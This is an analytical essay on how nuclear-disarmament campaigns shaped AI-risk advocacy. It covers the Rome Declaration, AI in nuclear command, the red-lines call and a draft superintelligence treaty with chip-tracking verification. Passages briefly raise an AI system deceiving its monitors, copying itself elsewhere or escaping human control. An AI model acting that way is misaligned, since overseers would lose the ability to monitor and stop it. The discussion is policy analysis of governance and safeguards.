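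The doctors were echoing a demand that came from people who worked on AI. Common Dreams noted in its report on the article that thousands of these people and their supporters had already signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause on advanced systems. The doctors added their profession's standing to the demand. They reminded colleagues that IPPNW had won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for its "principled, authoritative and evidence-based arguments" about nuclear war, and continued, "We must do the same with AI," as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ*.

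The borrowing is unusually clear here, because campaigners from the older cause named that cause as their model. But the model suits some of their subjects better than others. In the 1980s doctors could describe with authority what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, because colleagues had treated the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They have similar authority on unemployment, which epidemiologists have studied for decades. They had no patients or clinical records to draw on for AGI, and had to rely on computer scientists who disagreed with one another.

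The doctors could answer that they had never waited for complete evidence. Nobody has seen a full-scale nuclear war either, and IPPNW always argued that medicine must prevent what it cannot cure. The same reasoning might justify stopping AGI before anyone builds it. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it doesn't make doctors' estimates of the danger more reliable than anyone else's.

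CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects to the nuclear comparison in *Today's AI Threat*. It warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It was criticising a one-sentence statement on extinction that leading AI researchers signed later in May 2023. The objection applies less to the doctors' warnings about surveillance and unemployment, which do their damage gradually. It does apply to how Axios covered the doctors' article. *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reported a threat "akin to nuclear weapons in the 1980s" in its first sentence and left out the distinction between narrow AI and AGI.

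### IPPNW did not take up the moratorium

IPPNW's later statements show a different priority. At its world congress in Nagasaki, IPPNW (2025) listed the "rapid and unregulated development of artificial intelligence" and its possible use in nuclear command among the things making nuclear war and the climate crisis harder to deal with. The doctors and students there asked nuclear-armed states to disarm but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

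The congress also set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat. On IPPNW's page *Nuclear Weapons and AI*, the group makes two demands of governments. The nine nuclear-armed states must not integrate AI into the command and control of their weapons, and nobody should treat nuclear power as the answer to AI's demand for electricity. Both demands apply IPPNW's existing positions to a new technology, and neither limits how capable an AI system may become.

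The moratorium therefore remained a proposal by five authors, two of whom led IPPNW. There is no sign that the organisation rejected it. It may have concentrated on nuclear weapons, where it had expertise, and left AGI to others.

### How AI could make a false alarm worse

Nuclear command and control is the chain of sensors, people and communication links between a possible attack and a response. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Officers judge whether the alarm is real, advisers set out the options, and a leader decides. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less, so the leader may have only a few minutes to decide.

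IPPNW warns on its page of "self-taught machines" deciding on their own whether to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on this possibility and neglect more realistic ones. Melissa Parke (2023), the executive director of ICAN, had already looked at some of those. She argued that AI could raise the risk of war even if a person made the final decision, because it would change what that person knew and how long they had to think.

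Parke's claim about time is debatable. Suppose a leader has ten minutes and analysts need six to assess the alarm. If software cuts the analysis to two minutes, the leader has eight minutes left instead of four. The benefit disappears only if others react to the faster analysis. Planners might set an earlier launch deadline because the briefing will be ready sooner, or a rival might speed up its own forces.

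Parke describes a second, more convincing route. Nuclear-armed states rely on missiles that an enemy can't find, especially those on submarines. If AI could find them by searching satellite images and sonar recordings, a government might fear losing its missiles at the start of a war and plan to use them sooner. This could happen even if the software never made a mistake.

False alarms are the danger nuclear campaigners know best. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it false. The system showed only a handful of missiles, which would have been an unusual way to start a nuclear war, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Parke asks whether he would have made the same decision if AI had been involved. She writes that reporting an attack would surely have triggered retaliation, but this is an overstatement, because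 his superiors might also have had doubts. Still, ground radar gave Petrov a check that did not depend on the satellites, and AI could weaken such checks without anyone noticing.

In a hypothetical example, the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. The satellites never miss an attack, but they raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about one alarm in 100 is then real, so an officer who sees one should doubt it. If a radar network has the same record and its errors are independent of the satellites', both will raise a false alarm on the same day only about once in 100 million days. When both report an attack, it is therefore real about 99 times in 100.

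The air force then installs one AI program to interpret both sets of signals. Each sensor's error rate stays the same. But if one in ten of the satellites' false alarms now comes from a fault in the shared program that also causes a false radar alarm, a double alarm is real only about 9 times in 100. The officers still see two confirmations and may trust them as much as before.

Such faults would be hard to find in advance. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) distinguishes rule-based systems, which follow fixed rules and so reach the same decision each time, from neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. No country has launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so developers would have to train a neural network largely on simulated attacks. It might then misread a rocket test or a strange reflection that nobody had simulated, and engineers might not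 be able to tell why.

The program might also advise leaders. AI Frontiers reports that language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises in war games run by researchers at King's College London. Models may treat a game as fiction, so the result doesn't show what they would advise a president. It is still a reason for caution about having a model summarise a doubtful alarm and draft the list of responses. A leader with five minutes to decide would formally be in control but would know only what was in the summary. Parke quotes the psychologist John Hawley's finding that people are "very poor" at supervising automated systems and stepping in when needed. Article 36 had made the same complaint about autonomous weapons.

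AI might also have helped Petrov's superiors recognize that the satellites were probably detecting sunlight on clouds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI could be useful in planning, in predicting when equipment needs maintenance and even in strengthening human oversight. A program kept separate from the sensors and used only to find reasons to doubt an alarm could make an accidental war less likely. Excluding AI from nuclear command altogether would rule out such a program.

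### What governments have promised

China and the United States affirmed on 16 November 2024 that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have gone further, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Chinese and American promise does not mention how the decision is informed, so a person could still decide on the basis of a warning that no other person had checked.

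The UN General Assembly noted these promises in its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on the use of these weapons. The dangers it listed included shorter response times, hacking, and false or misleading AI output.

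The UN General Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that none of the nuclear weapons states voted for it. The United States and Russia had voted against it in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

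A government can oppose the resolution and still keep people in charge of its missiles. It may not want other countries to discuss how its warning system works, and the resolution covers much more than the decision to launch. But rivals have less reason to trust a promise that each state interprets for itself. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would have to examine highly secret software to learn whether an AI program had analysed the radar data. The Texas National Security Review article accepts that this makes agreements hard to verify, and relies partly on limits that states impose on themselves.

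The Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety group, wrote in a policy paper with the think tank Strategic Foresight Group that most leaders and experts wanted AI "nowhere near the nuclear button". The paper proposed voluntary national measures and a high-level political declaration, which are much weaker than the treaties that nuclear campaigners usually demand.

### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people met for three days at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence, for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits IPPNW and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War with starting the meeting, and names the Vatican as host. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes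 Pugwash as an organising partner. The assembly grew out of a meeting in Chicago a year earlier, which a group of laureates had organised with Pugwash, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, according to UChicago News.

Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the guests in 2026 included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as nuclear specialists, peace campaigners and religious leaders. Pope Leo XIV had published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, that May, and the organisers adopted his phrase "unarmed and disarming peace".

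*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the statement by participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, is better known as the Rome Declaration. It calls for an international treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, "so that meaningful human control is maintained", and says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It also asks nuclear-armed states to review how well their forces are protected against unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.

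The word "reckless" doesn't specify which uses of AI are unacceptable. It presumably allows a program that predicts when a radar will need new parts and rules out one that can launch missiles, but a program that combines satellite and radar data could be judged either way. IPPNW had gone to the meeting to argue for "a permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons, so the final wording was milder than it wanted. Perhaps fewer people would have agreed to stronger wording, though the declaration includes no account of how they settled on it.

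The vagueness of "reckless" does not necessarily prevent a ban, since the cluster munition talks also began with a vague adjective, "unacceptable". But most of the governments in those talks wanted a treaty. A ban on reckless integration would be useful only if the states that own nuclear weapons agreed to it, and none of them had supported even the General Assembly's request for human control.

The participants also asked governments, companies and international organisations to make possible a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", meaning development of the most capable systems of the day, with shared ways of verifying it and testing systems inside and outside the companies. They set no date or speed for the slowdown, and no level of capability at which it should begin. They were more definite about AI that improves itself, saying that no organisation should start, and no government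 should allow, a fully automated process of this kind without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, stop it.

This comes close to the doctors' demand of 2023, and Mitchell was involved both times. But McCoy and colleagues wanted development of self-improving AGI to stop, while the Rome wording would let a company go ahead if it could monitor and halt the process. That would be a real safeguard only if the system could not deceive the people monitoring it or copy itself elsewhere, and whether anyone can guarantee this is one of the hard questions in AI safety.

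On 29 July, two weeks after the meeting, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". Clarke reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control its pace. The laureates may have encouraged some of the signatories, but people inside the companies had their own reasons to worry, and two weeks is a short time to gather so many signatures.

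### ICAN, Pugwash and the Bulletin

The organisations behind the nuclear campaigns disagree mainly about how much to take on beyond AI in nuclear command. ICAN's position, as Parke describes it, is the narrowest. She considers AI "another layer of risk" on top of an already unacceptable danger. She supports a treaty on autonomous weapons as a first step, but thinks that regulation will never make nuclear weapons safe and that governments should join the 2017 treaty banning them. When Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, she complained that the prime minister had not mentioned AI in nuclear weapons.

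Mitchell made a similar argument in Rome. IPPNW quotes her as saying that the integration of AI into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed", so "we must eliminate nuclear weapons". The first claim is hard to reconcile with IPPNW's demand that states keep AI out of these systems. A government that refuses to remove AI from its nuclear systems also seems unlikely to give up the weapons themselves. The strength of her argument is that abolition would deal with false alarms, hackers and bad advice all at once, whatever happened to AI afterwards.

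Pugwash treats AI more broadly. Its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, told the assembly that without effective governance AI could "magnify global risks", and compared the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age. The day before, Pugwash had gathered 20 specialists for a workshop. *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists among its topics possible lessons for AI governance from the control of nuclear and other weapons. The report sets out a range of views and is not Pugwash policy.

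The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a magazine, not a campaign, but its Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock, which makes its opinions widely known. Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who chairs the board, told reporters in Rome that AI is "a technology we do not understand" and that it is developing faster than people can comprehend. That worry would remain even if every nuclear-armed state kept AI away from its missiles. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026), the Bulletin's report on the meeting, likewise described two arms races, one in nuclear weapons and one in AI.

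Some nuclear campaigners have taken new jobs working on AI, including Beatrice Fihn, who went from ICAN to Lex International, and two senior staff members of Stop Killer Robots. They took up AI through autonomous weapons, where they could use their knowledge of treaties and diplomats. Their careers are evidence that campaigners move from one weapons campaign to another, but not that nuclear campaigners move into work on alignment.

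AI safety advocates and nuclear campaigners both spoke at a webinar on AI in nuclear weapons systems that IPPNW, ICAN and Pugwash held in January 2025. Parke, Mitchell and Terumi Tanaka, who represents survivors of the atomic bombings, appeared with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. The nuclear groups had therefore heard from people who fear loss of control well before the Nagasaki congress, but they still made nuclear command their priority.

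### Room for alignment

The BMJ Global Health paper leaves plenty of room for work on alignment, because its argument about AGI concerns a system that stops doing what its makers want. It says less about how to build a system that would do what they want. A moratorium would give researchers more time to work on that problem, but not a method for solving it. The paper sensibly recommends advocacy to its medical readers.

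A campaigner who wants AI kept out of nuclear command does not need to address alignment, because a ban, if it holds, excludes aligned and misaligned software alike. Alignment matters once governments allow some uses. For example, if developers penalise a warning program heavily for missing an attack and only slightly for a false alarm, it will learn to report attacks on weak evidence. This is an alignment problem because the program does what its developers trained it to do, but nobody wanted the result. The General Assembly listed errors like this among the "inherent technical limitations" of AI and called for human oversight rather than better training.

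A firewall around nuclear command also would not protect against a misaligned system elsewhere. Such a system could still damage power grids or help someone make a biological weapon. It might also raise the risk of nuclear war from outside, by breaking into a warning network or spreading false reports of an attack. The review of nuclear forces proposed in Rome would cover some of these risks, since it includes manipulation by AI that no army chose to install.

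The Rome Declaration also uses the word "alignment", but more broadly than most researchers do. Under the declaration, AI should be "in alignment with humanity's interests, including international law and respect for human rights". A model that helped a government plan an unlawful attack, as its developer and user both intended, would be aligned by the usual definition but not by this one. Disarmament campaigners had good reason to prefer the broader definition, since they have spent decades opposing weapons that worked as their owners intended. The broader definition is also harder to test, because an engineer can compare a model's behaviour with its instructions more easily than with humanity's interests.

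IPPNW publicised little of this. Its report on the assembly led with the elimination of nuclear weapons and mentioned neither the slowdown nor the clause on self-improving AI. The search-engine description of *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's page for public signatures, presents it as a call for "the disarming of AI-enabled nuclear systems".

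## What campaigns for a treaty on superintelligence borrowed

Ten months before the Rome assembly asked for limits on self-improving AI, campaigners outside the nuclear movement made a similar demand of governments. Between September and November 2025 they published a call for international "red lines", a one-sentence statement against superintelligence and two versions of a draft treaty. They worried mainly that humans would lose control of AI. Like the landmine campaigners, they wanted outright prohibitions and recruited famous supporters. But the draft treaty relies on inspectors, numerical limits and registers of equipment, as the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow did.

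### Red lines by the end of 2026

The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025, according to the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, 2025). CeSIA had started the call with the policy group The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at first, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

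The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. Its website suggests some limits on how people use AI, such as bans on letting it launch nuclear weapons or kill people without meaningful human control. It also suggests that nobody should build AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without permission, or that people could not shut down at once if they lost control of it.

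A reader commenting on the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, regretted that the call did not mention extinction. One of the organisers replied that the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, because advisers and early signatories thought policymakers would find it more concrete. They do not credit Article 36 with the phrase, and by 2025 they could have found it in many UN documents.

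The term "red lines" has a different history. AI scientists from China and the West used it at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, described in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they recalled how scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avoid nuclear catastrophe. The organisers of the 2025 call list this statement among their forerunners.

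At the launch, the organisers cited five precedents: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a UN declaration on human cloning and the High Seas Treaty. By mid-2026 they had added the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban. They wrote that the last two showed what "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" could achieve without the largest military powers.

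This is the clearest acknowledgement of the ban campaigns in any of the texts. But the organisers added the examples after they had settled on their demand, so the treaties were probably an argument for the demand rather than its source. Still, the plan published at the launch was already rather like the Ottawa process. It had a short deadline and suggested that a group of willing states might open treaty negotiations with a joint ministerial statement.

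A few people with experience of disarmament signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its *Individual Signatories*. Jürgen Altmann co-founded the robot arms control committee ICRAC, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the agency that inspects chemical weapons sites. Others include Diego Latella of the Union of Scientists for Disarmament and Alex Glaser, who co-directs a programme on science and global security at Princeton. The organisations that signed include one peace group, Peace Movement Aotearoa of New Zealand, but not Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICAN or Stop Killer Robots.

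By mid-2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries and spoken to diplomats from more than twenty. They reported that participants kept naming the same six dangers, including loss of control and lethal autonomous weapons, but did not mention any government offering to start negotiations.

### A prohibition in one sentence

The Future of Life Institute, which had helped organise the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. More than 800 people had signed it, according to The Nation's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement's website counted 71,390 signatures in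 mid-2026, while a Future of Life Institute listing gives 134,015, perhaps from a different date.

The signatories had little in common beyond their support for the prohibition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, mentions Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a papal adviser on AI. The statement cites no treaty as a precedent, but its signatories include Jon Wolfsthal, who handled arms control at the White House under Barack Obama, and Beatrice Fihn, who ran the nuclear-ban campaign ICAN when it won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. Hardin lists Fihn only as a Nobel laureate and does not mention ICAN. Fihn's signature shows that she supported the prohibition, but there is no sign that she helped to design it.

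Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that the sentence was easy to sign only because it left out enforcement. He argued that any real version would need a global organisation with enormous power. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* collects several replies. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The cluster munition talks also began without a definition.

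Tegmark's reply addresses the missing definitions, but Ball was mainly worried about power. Another supporter answered that concern more directly, saying that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. That is true, but most such bans are useful even if some people break them. Judging how much power a ban on superintelligence would need requires looking at a proposal that includes enforcement.

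### The draft treaty

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book's website carries a 15-article treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". In November four of the institute's researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has no signatories. None of the ten people thanked by name in the revision is a well-known disarmament campaigner.

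Members would promise never to build superintelligence. Since nobody knows how much training would produce it, they would also limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, though dozens of models had already passed that limit by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard AI chip that year, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and, at half their top speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

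Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, a step Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

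### The treaty clause by clause

Scher and colleagues name their precedents for the preamble and the first ten articles, which makes the borrowing unusually easy to check. The table marks these precedents "named". "Similar" means an older treaty has a comparable rule, whether or not the drafters had it in mind.

| Part of the draft | Arms control and nuclear precedents | Precedents from the weapons bans |
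|---|---|---|
| Preamble and I: never build superintelligence | NPT (named) | Blinding laser protocol (named) |
| III: governing bodies | US–Soviet missile treaties, nuclear inspectors' governing board (named) | None |
| IV: limits on training | 1974 limit on nuclear tests, START, 1922 limits on warships (named) | None |
| V–VII: declare chips, track production, monitor use | START, nuclear and chemical weapons inspections (named) | Mine Ban Treaty reports on stockpiles (similar) |
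| VIII–IX: restrict research | US nuclear secrecy law, jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists (named) | None |
| X: inspections at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention (named) | Mine Ban Treaty fact-finding missions (similar) |
| XI: disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention (similar) | Mine Ban Treaty requests for clarification (similar) |
| XII: sabotage or force against violators | Right of self-defence in the UN Charter (named in the clause) | None |
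| XIV: regular reviews | NPT, in nearly the same words (similar) | Mine Ban Treaty review conferences (similar) |
| XV: withdrawal | NPT, in nearly the same words (similar) | 2017 nuclear ban, which uses the same formula (similar) |

(Article II contains definitions, and Article XIII lets officials test the models that members train.)

The treaty's design comes overwhelmingly from arms control. The idea of exchanging the locations of weapons is taken from START, the 1991 agreement that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces. The cameras and seals are those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The only weapons ban Scher and colleagues name is the protocol on blinding lasers, which owed little to the Ottawa method. They considered even that too weak, because it would not stop someone from making such a laser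 by accident.

In one respect, though, the draft is closer to the Mine Ban Treaty than to the NPT. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them. The draft would forbid every member to build superintelligence, including those that lead in AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention also applies the same ban to all its members, so the idea need not have come from the landmine campaign.

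The revision moved further towards great-power arms control. In September the drafters proposed a new international agency, with one vote for each country in its general conference and a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote. In November they replaced the council with one that would at first consist only of the United States and China. Both would have to approve an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The same requirement for unanimity has held up the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

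They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. China and the United States could still watch each other with satellites and spies, and the draft forbids members to interfere. That would help them find a large data centre, but perhaps not learn what was running inside it.

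### Where the public tactics came from

It is harder to show that the tactics came from the ban campaigns. In 1955, long before anyone campaigned against landmines, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on nuclear war, signed mostly by Nobel laureates, and the Pugwash Conferences grew out of it. AI researchers had used open letters since 2015. The landmine campaigners relied more on survivors, field surveys and a group of friendly governments, and the campaigns against superintelligence had none of these in 2025.

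A reader of the Red Lines launch post saw the lack of victims as a serious weakness. He wrote that governments had agreed to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because everyone could see examples of the danger, and he feared they would not act on AI until after a disaster. The preventive ban on blinding lasers is a partial counterexample, but an AI system that escapes human control is much harder to imagine than blindness.

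Stigma plays a small part in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could push dangerous research "outside of accepted social norms", since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They do not credit disarmament campaigners with this idea. Stigma might work better on AI researchers than on armies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, and most of them could find other work. But a government determined to build superintelligence could probably replace them, as the Pentagon replaced Google on Project Maven.

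### When one country stays outside

A partial ban on landmines does good roughly in proportion to the number of countries that join. If ten armies each lay 1,000 mines a year and eight stop, the number of new mines falls by 80 per cent. Farmers in the eight countries are safer whatever the other two armies do, and stigma may in time restrain those two as well. This is why Canada could go ahead with a ban without the United States, Russia or China.

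A partial ban on superintelligence might do much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Superintelligence built in one country could harm people everywhere, including in countries that had banned it.

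How much a single outsider matters depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. Suppose ten developers are trying, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 years. If eight stop, the chance that at least one of the other two succeeds is still 99 per cent. But if each has only a 20 per cent chance, stopping eight reduces the chance that anyone succeeds from 89 per cent to 36 per cent. A partial ban would then be well worth having, especially if it included the most capable developers. The drafters think the first case is closer to the truth, or will be soon, so they want every country to join.

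Nuclear weapons fall in between. By 2026, 95 countries had signed the 2017 treaty banning them, but 21 of them had not ratified it, and no nuclear-armed state had joined. As with superintelligence, one country outside the ban could do terrible damage to those inside it.

But barring accidents, a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it. Campaigners can hope that stigma will affect that decision even in a country that never signs. A taboo much older than the treaty may help explain why no country has used one in war since 1945, though fear of retaliation may matter more. With superintelligence, the drafters expect building it to be the dangerous step. Once a system had escaped control, there would be no later decision for stigma to influence. If they are wrong and people could safely keep such a system switched off, a treaty like the nuclear ban would do more good.

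The countries that wrote the nuclear ban postponed choosing an authority to verify disarmament, which was reasonable because none of them had warheads to inspect. A treaty on superintelligence would need a verifier from the start, because its members would include the countries with the most to hide.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

The NPT has failed too often to reassure anyone who shares the drafters' fears. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Four failures in more than fifty years is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be disastrous for superintelligence, as the drafters acknowledge in a footnote.

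Article XII of the September draft would let members sabotage or bomb a data centre in a country that was building superintelligence, even if that country had never joined the treaty. They would have to try sanctions and other measures first unless time was short. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. The clause invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if "an armed attack occurs". Few governments would accept that training an AI model is an armed attack. The drafters found precedents for monitoring other countries' weapons, but they had much less to support attacking a country that has broken no promise.

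Sceptics also doubt that anyone can inspect AI as the IAEA inspects uranium, because software is easy to copy and hide. Scher and colleagues answer that the chips it runs on are not easy to copy or hide. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print their finest features. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips. They are less sure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, although the limit they propose is 16. This is a good answer as long as training takes many chips, but better algorithms would remove that need.

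In drafting their treaty, Scher and colleagues also assumed that inspectors would mainly need to catch people training new models. In November 2025 they thought that existing models could not yet do much to advance superintelligence development, so members could go on using them. They warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it, which would be much more intrusive. That point might have been close by July 2026, judging by the developers' warning that Clarke reported. The treaty would probably need to be stricter now than their draft.

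Others fear that an authoritarian state could misuse the powers in the draft treaty, which would have governments track chips, interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence, which would be worse. Their warning is fair, but it applies only if somebody solves alignment, and they think developers are not on course to do that in time.

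A commenter on the Red Lines launch post objected to the Biological Weapons Convention as a model because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union violated it. The organiser who replied agreed that this was a problem, said it was why the call asks for verification and enforcement, and proposed a body like the IAEA to inspect AI companies. So although the organisers later cited the Mine Ban Treaty, they turned to nuclear arms control to explain how their red lines would work.

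### What the Uppsala researchers found

Two studies from Uppsala University test how well the history of arms control supports these plans. Both are quick analyses from a two-day research event in April 2026, and they use the university's database of 128 agreements.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted the agreements by how members check on one another. Agreements with independent inspectors rank highest, followed by those where states only report on themselves, and then those where states can only raise concerns. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

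The draft treaty on superintelligence therefore depends on a kind of agreement that governments have almost stopped making. Wan and colleagues think inspection regimes need some trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, as they did when the Cold War was ending. That is plausible, but counting treaties by decade cannot show it. For autonomous weapons, they recommend the method used for cluster munitions. They accept that this would not bind the largest military powers at first, but a treaty on superintelligence would have to bind those powers from the start.

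The other study, *Signed but Not Sealed*, is more encouraging to people who want inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues examined why states sign some agreements and then fail to ratify them. They compared agreements by how many ways they had to verify compliance, whether they had procedures for disputes, and whether they were bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the share of signatories that failed to ratify. That share was even slightly smaller for agreements with more verification.

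The database doesn't show that governments would accept inspectors in their data centres, because it contains only agreements that states were willing to conclude and leaves out any very intrusive treaty they refused to negotiate. Counting the ways to verify compliance also gives a satellite photograph the same weight as a foreign official inside a laboratory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with looser rules.

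They suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap, although they did not test this. In the United States a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999. If they are right, the superintelligence statement may matter more to a treaty's chances than the exact limits in the draft. The Future of Life Institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. But respondents did not have to give up anything, and senators would also hear from the companies that would have to.

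## Did the focus on weapons draw attention away from alignment?

Critics usually accuse people who warn of extinction from AI of drawing attention away from present harms, such as biased software. One can also ask whether the weapons campaigns drew attention away from alignment, since they were asking governments to worry about AI years before most politicians had heard of the alignment problem. Four claims about the campaigns' effect are easy to confuse, but each predicts something different.

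| Claim | What we should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Weapons took attention and money from alignment | Coverage, debates or grants for alignment fell, or grew more slowly, as weapons got more |
| The campaign split AI governance into military and civilian halves | Lawmakers left out military AI because a separate weapons process existed |
| "Killer robots" made all talk of dangerous AI sound like science fiction | People who hear the phrase take warnings about loss of control less seriously |
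| The campaign opened doors for later warnings about advanced AI | Officials who first dealt with weapons went on to loss of control, often through the same people |

More than one of these could be true. The campaign might have got alignment a hearing at the UN while making newspaper readers laugh at the subject.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the more common accusation that talk of extinction distracts from other problems with AI. A critic has to show that a change followed the talk, that the talk caused it, and that the change took something away from the neglected subject. For example, talk of extinction and investment in AI rose together, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both. The same three steps apply to the claim that the focus on weapons drew attention away from alignment.

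### Press and parliament

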